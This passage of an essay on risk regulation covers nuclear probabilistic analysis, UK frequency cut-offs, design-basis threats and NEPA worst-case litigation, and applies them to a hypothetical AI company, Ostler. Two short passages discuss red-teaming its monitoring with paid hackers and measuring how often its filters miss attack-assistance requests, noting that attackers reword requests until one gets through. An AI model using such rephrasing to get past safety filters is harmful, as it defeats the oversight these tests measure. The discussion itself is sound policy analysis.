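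The researchers found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break. In 1978, reviewers concluded that the study's methods were useful but that the researchers had greatly understated their uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Designers had expected that a plant that could survive the largest leak would also cope with smaller ones, much as British officials expected that a plan for influenza would cover other pandemics.

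The study's total is harder to judge. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would predict about one severe accident. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, counting Fukushima's three melted cores as one accident. If the predicted rate applied to all reactors, the chance of three or more would have been about 8%. That is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but the study covered only two American reactor designs.

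### Probabilities beside the old rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. One is that possible accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the plant could add about 5 in 10 million a year. In 1995 the NRC decided to use probabilistic analysis more widely, wherever the methods and data were good enough. It kept the older engineering rules and the principle of several layers of protection, so a plant still needed a working cooling system even if the calculated probability of an accident was low.

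New reactor designs have since made the old design-basis accidents less useful. A reactor cooled by molten salt, for example, has no high-pressure water pipe to break. The existing rules are largely tailored to large water-cooled plants, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), and in 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that suit other designs. The new rules, known as Part 53, took effect in April 2026. They let designers use risk analyses to work out a plant's safety and security requirements, as Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported.

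Part 53 is optional, and the older licensing routes remain open (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). Those routes may change, because the NRC is revising all its regulations under a presidential order, which K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls the background to the new rule. The US took half a century to move from its first full probabilistic study of reactors to a licensing route designed around such analysis.

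### The British cut-off

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) combines three kinds of analysis. In one of them, design-basis analysis, "risk is not quantified", according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). Designers assume a fault, then add the worst single failure in the safety equipment, the worst maintenance outage the rules allow and the worst permitted operating state. They must also show that a slightly more severe fault would not cause a disproportionately larger release of radiation.

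However, designers need a frequency to decide which faults to include. They may leave out a fault inside the plant if they expect it to occur less than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards such as earthquakes, the limit is once in 10,000 years, and designers must estimate the frequency cautiously because data on extreme events are poor. Both limits are numerical cut-offs for plausibility. Departments proposing risks for the UK's national register once had to apply the same cut-off as for faults inside the plant, a 1 in 100,000 chance a year.

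Nobody can confirm such a low frequency from plants' operating records, because the world has accumulated only about a fifteenth of the 300,000 accident-free years required. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. If a control system fails once in 100 years, and the device that should catch the failure doesn't work one time in 1,000, the combination should occur once in 100,000 years. The calculation is only right if the two failures are independent. The power failures at Fukushima in 2011 were not, because the same earthquake cut off the outside electricity and caused the tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators.

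Designers could also get around the cut-off by splitting one fault into many variants, each rare enough to leave out, so ONR forbids them to subdivide similar faults for this purpose. A risk register that describes only one form of a new disease can similarly understate the risk by leaving out the other forms.

For a fault below the cut-off, ONR still requires the operator to show by other means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. ONR expects probabilistic analysis for every power reactor, which adds up the contributions of many faults and helps to find weak points in complex systems. For the most hazardous plants, operators must also do *severe accident analysis*, which usually starts by assuming that the reactor is already badly damaged. They can then decide what equipment and emergency plans would limit the harm without first agreeing on how the damage came about. ONR does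 not let an operator dismiss a severe accident merely because its calculated probability is low.

In July 2026 ONR published a draft replacement for these principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December as the expected date of the final version. The draft keeps the 1 in 100,000 cut-off for faults inside the plant and lists the radiation doses, in millisieverts (mSv), that ONR would regard as unacceptable for someone outside the site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources.

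| How often the fault starts | Dose above which the risk is unacceptable |
|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 1 mSv |
| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | 10 mSv |
| Once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | 100 mSv |

Each step makes the fault ten times rarer and allows ten times the dose, so the expected dose stays roughly constant. ONR also proposes a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on a site's total risk of accidents that kill 100 or more people. Ostler's limit of 0.3 percentage points a year, for an outage that could kill hundreds, is 300 times looser. ONR (2026) intends to update the nuclear figures after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

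The draft makes an exception for hazards whose frequency designers can't derive. They may instead design against a "surrogate maximum credible event", which is close to a reasonable worst-case scenario, if they can justify the one they define. ONR is willing to accept a scenario without a frequency, but as a fallback for particular hazards in a system that uses frequencies nearly everywhere else.

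### Choosing an attacker to resist

Guards at a nuclear plant prepare for a *design-basis threat*, a description of the attackers they must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the details of the American version secret, but the public part includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The description contains no estimate of how often such attacks will happen.

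An event can lead a regulator to change the threat that plants must defend against, even if it provides no estimate of frequency. In February 1993 an intruder drove a car through the gates of Three Mile Island, and later that month terrorists exploded a van bomb under the World Trade Center. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the threat in 1994, although neither event showed how often anyone would bomb a reactor.

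The NRC also excluded attackers that a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to resist, and left protection against air attacks to the armed forces and other federal agencies. Campaigners challenged the exclusion of air attacks in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the rule, with one judge dissenting in part.

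Whoever sets this cut-off may be tempted to include only the attackers that companies can afford to resist. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had removed some weapons from the draft threat after industry objected. The auditors thought this created the appearance that the NRC had considered what was feasible for industry instead of what terrorists could do. Dividing responsibility is still reasonable if someone else handles the threats that companies aren't required to resist. The air force can defend a plant's airspace, for example. If Ostler decides that stopping spies from a major state is the government's job, it should check that the government agrees.

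Ostler has already described the attackers in its capability threshold as competent hackers with no background in power systems. It could test its monitoring by paying such a group to misuse the model and seeing whether staff catch them. A pass would show that the monitoring can stop attackers of that kind, however many there are.

### The worst-case rule of 1978

The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and to publish an *environmental impact statement* for those with the most significant effects. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, made a rule for cases where important information was missing. If an agency could not obtain the information, or could do so only at exorbitant cost, and still wanted to proceed, it had to include in the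 statement a "worst case analysis" and some indication of how probable the worst case was.

In a 1983 case about a proposed oil port in Texas, for example, an appeals court required officials to analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo. Critics of the rule, many of them in government and industry, complained that it had no natural stopping point, because an opponent of a project could always describe something worse. The requirement to indicate a probability did little to help, because it applied in exactly the cases where agencies lacked information.

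In 1983 the Council proposed guidance under which the rule would apply only to effects that passed an initial threshold of probability. It withdrew the proposal after some commenters feared that this would weaken the study of rare catastrophes. In 1985 it suggested replacing the rule, explaining that it was worried about courts pushing agencies beyond the "rule of reason", the principle that they need not study remote and highly speculative effects (Council on Environmental Quality, 1985).

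The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) then abolished the worst-case requirement, which it said could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". An agency that lacked information instead had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and assess the effects by generally accepted methods. It also had to report credible opposing views, so it couldn't rely only on scientists who favoured its project.

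The rule still covered unlikely catastrophes, because the Council defined "reasonably foreseeable" effects to include catastrophic ones "even if their probability of occurrence is low", as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and was not pure conjecture. Agencies therefore had to decide whether there was evidence for an effect, rather than whether it was likely enough. This test suits a harm that has never happened but whose causes scientists understand. It is less helpful with a new technology, because there may be no generally accepted method for assessing it.

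The Council also dropped the requirement that agencies indicate a probability. Some people had asked it to require probabilities, but it only encouraged agencies to include them when they were "relatively reliable" and would put the analysis in perspective. It declined to require formal risk assessment because projects varied widely and a prescribed method might soon be out of date.

#### The Supreme Court and the ski resort

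The Ninth Circuit continued to require worst-case analyses after the Council had abolished the requirement. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes two such rulings that were then before the Supreme Court. One concerned a ski resort that the US Forest Service wanted to allow in Washington state's Methow Valley. The state's game department feared that development around the resort could cut the local mule deer herd by more than half, while the Forest Service expected a much smaller loss. The Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service had to analyse the worst case because there was so much uncertainty.

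In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that the Act did not require a worst-case analysis, and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to change its rule, since critics had argued that the old one gave too much weight to highly speculative harms. Agencies still had to study serious effects under uncertainty, but they no longer had to analyze the worst case.

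### Terrorism at Diablo Canyon

A later dispute tested whether an agency could go further and ignore a harm because nobody could state its probability. In December 2001, three months after the 11 September attacks, the operator of California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant applied to store used fuel there in up to 140 casks. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the NRC's environmental review to cover a terrorist attack on the casks.

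In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the court set out the NRC's four reasons for refusing to analyse an attack on the store. The NRC argued that an attack was too remote from its decision to license the store; that nobody could determine the risk, so an analysis would probably be meaningless; that the law no longer required worst-case analysis; and that a public review was the wrong place to discuss security.

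The Ninth Circuit ruled against the NRC. The judges reasoned that the agency could hardly regard the risk of terrorism as insignificant when it was already working so hard to protect plants from it. They said the NRC could study how attackers might strike and what would follow without a precise probability. They also rejected the comparison with the old worst-case rule, because the group had asked for a range of possible effects and not only the most extreme one. The NRC still had to do the analysis, even though secrecy might limit what it published.

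The operator asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In its brief, the Department of Justice framed the question as whether the NRC must consider an attack even if the risk is "not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and has never answered the question.

#### What the NRC did next

*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011) describes the NRC's second attempt. Staff used information from the police and intelligence agencies to choose "plausible" attacks, including a ground assault and the impact of a large aircraft. They assumed that each attack took place and calculated the radiation dose to the nearest resident. Even in the most severe plausible cases, the dose was below 50 mSv.

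NRC staff called the probability of an attack "very low" and wrote that it could not readily be quantified but could be "qualitatively assessed to be acceptable". The NRC concluded that the store would have no significant environmental effect, so it did not need to write a full impact statement.

The group objected that the staff had left out credible attacks with worse effects, and asked to see the secret studies in a closed hearing. The NRC refused, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld both the refusal and the review. The NRC's conclusion depended on its choice of attacks, which nobody outside the government could check. Ostler would have the same problem if it told the public that its model was safe in every "plausible" scenario but kept the scenarios secret.

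#### The opposite ruling in New Jersey

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes New Jersey, disagreed with the Ninth in March 2009. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an air attack on the Oyster Creek plant before allowing it to run for another twenty years. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) reported that the court sided with the NRC.

The Third Circuit ruled for the NRC mainly because it held that renewing a licence was not a close enough cause of damage done by terrorists, whom the NRC did not control. That argument would apply even if the exact probability of an attack were known. The court added that the NRC had already analysed the consequences of severe reactor accidents and found that those of sabotage would be no worse.

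The NRC confined its new approach to the states covered by the Ninth Circuit, where the 2006 ruling also affected other agencies. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied the ruling to the redevelopment of a Navy site in San Diego. It found that the Navy had met its obligations, so the duty to consider an attack did not stop the project.

### What survived 2025

In February 2025, after an order from President Trump, the Council on Environmental Quality announced that it was withdrawing all its regulations under the Act, effective that April. The withdrawal removed the 1986 procedure for handling missing information, including the sentence under which unlikely catastrophes counted as reasonably foreseeable.

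The Act itself is still in force. Congress amended it in 2023 to require impact statements to cover "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects, but did not define the phrase to include unlikely catastrophes. Agencies now rely on their own procedures, which may differ. *Robertson* is also still binding, because the Supreme Court was interpreting the Act when it held that agencies need not analyse the worst case. The conflicting rulings on terrorism still apply too, each in its own region.

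Challengers will probably find it harder to win a case like the one about Diablo Canyon. In May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an environmental review should cover. In March 2026, the NRC also amended its list of actions that need no individual environmental review, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

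### When regulators ask for probabilities

Nuclear regulators started with scenarios and demanded probabilities as the field matured, while environmental regulation moved in the opposite direction. The Council on Environmental Quality required an indication of probability in 1978 and stopped requiring it in 1986. The difference is probably due to the evidence available. Reactors share pumps, valves and generators that fail often enough to leave records, whereas a ski resort and an oil port have so little in common that experience with one is of little use in assessing the other.

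The NRC's treatment of attacks supports this explanation. By 2007 it had decades of experience in calculating the probability of equipment failures, yet it assessed the likelihood of an attack on the Diablo Canyon casks only in words. Unlike equipment, attackers adapt to the defences. Secrecy and the prospect of a long public dispute may also have influenced the NRC, so this comparison alone isn't conclusive.

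An AI company has both kinds of problem. A regulator that followed the nuclear example would not expect Ostler to produce a reliable frequency for attacks on the grid, but it could reasonably ask how often Ostler's safeguards fail. If Ostler sent its filters 10,000 varied requests for help with such an attack and they missed 50, the measured failure rate would be 0.5% for requests of that kind. This rate does not estimate real attackers' chance of success, because they will keep rewording their requests until one gets through. A regulator could still use it to see whether the filters were getting better or worse, which it could not learn from another year without an outage.
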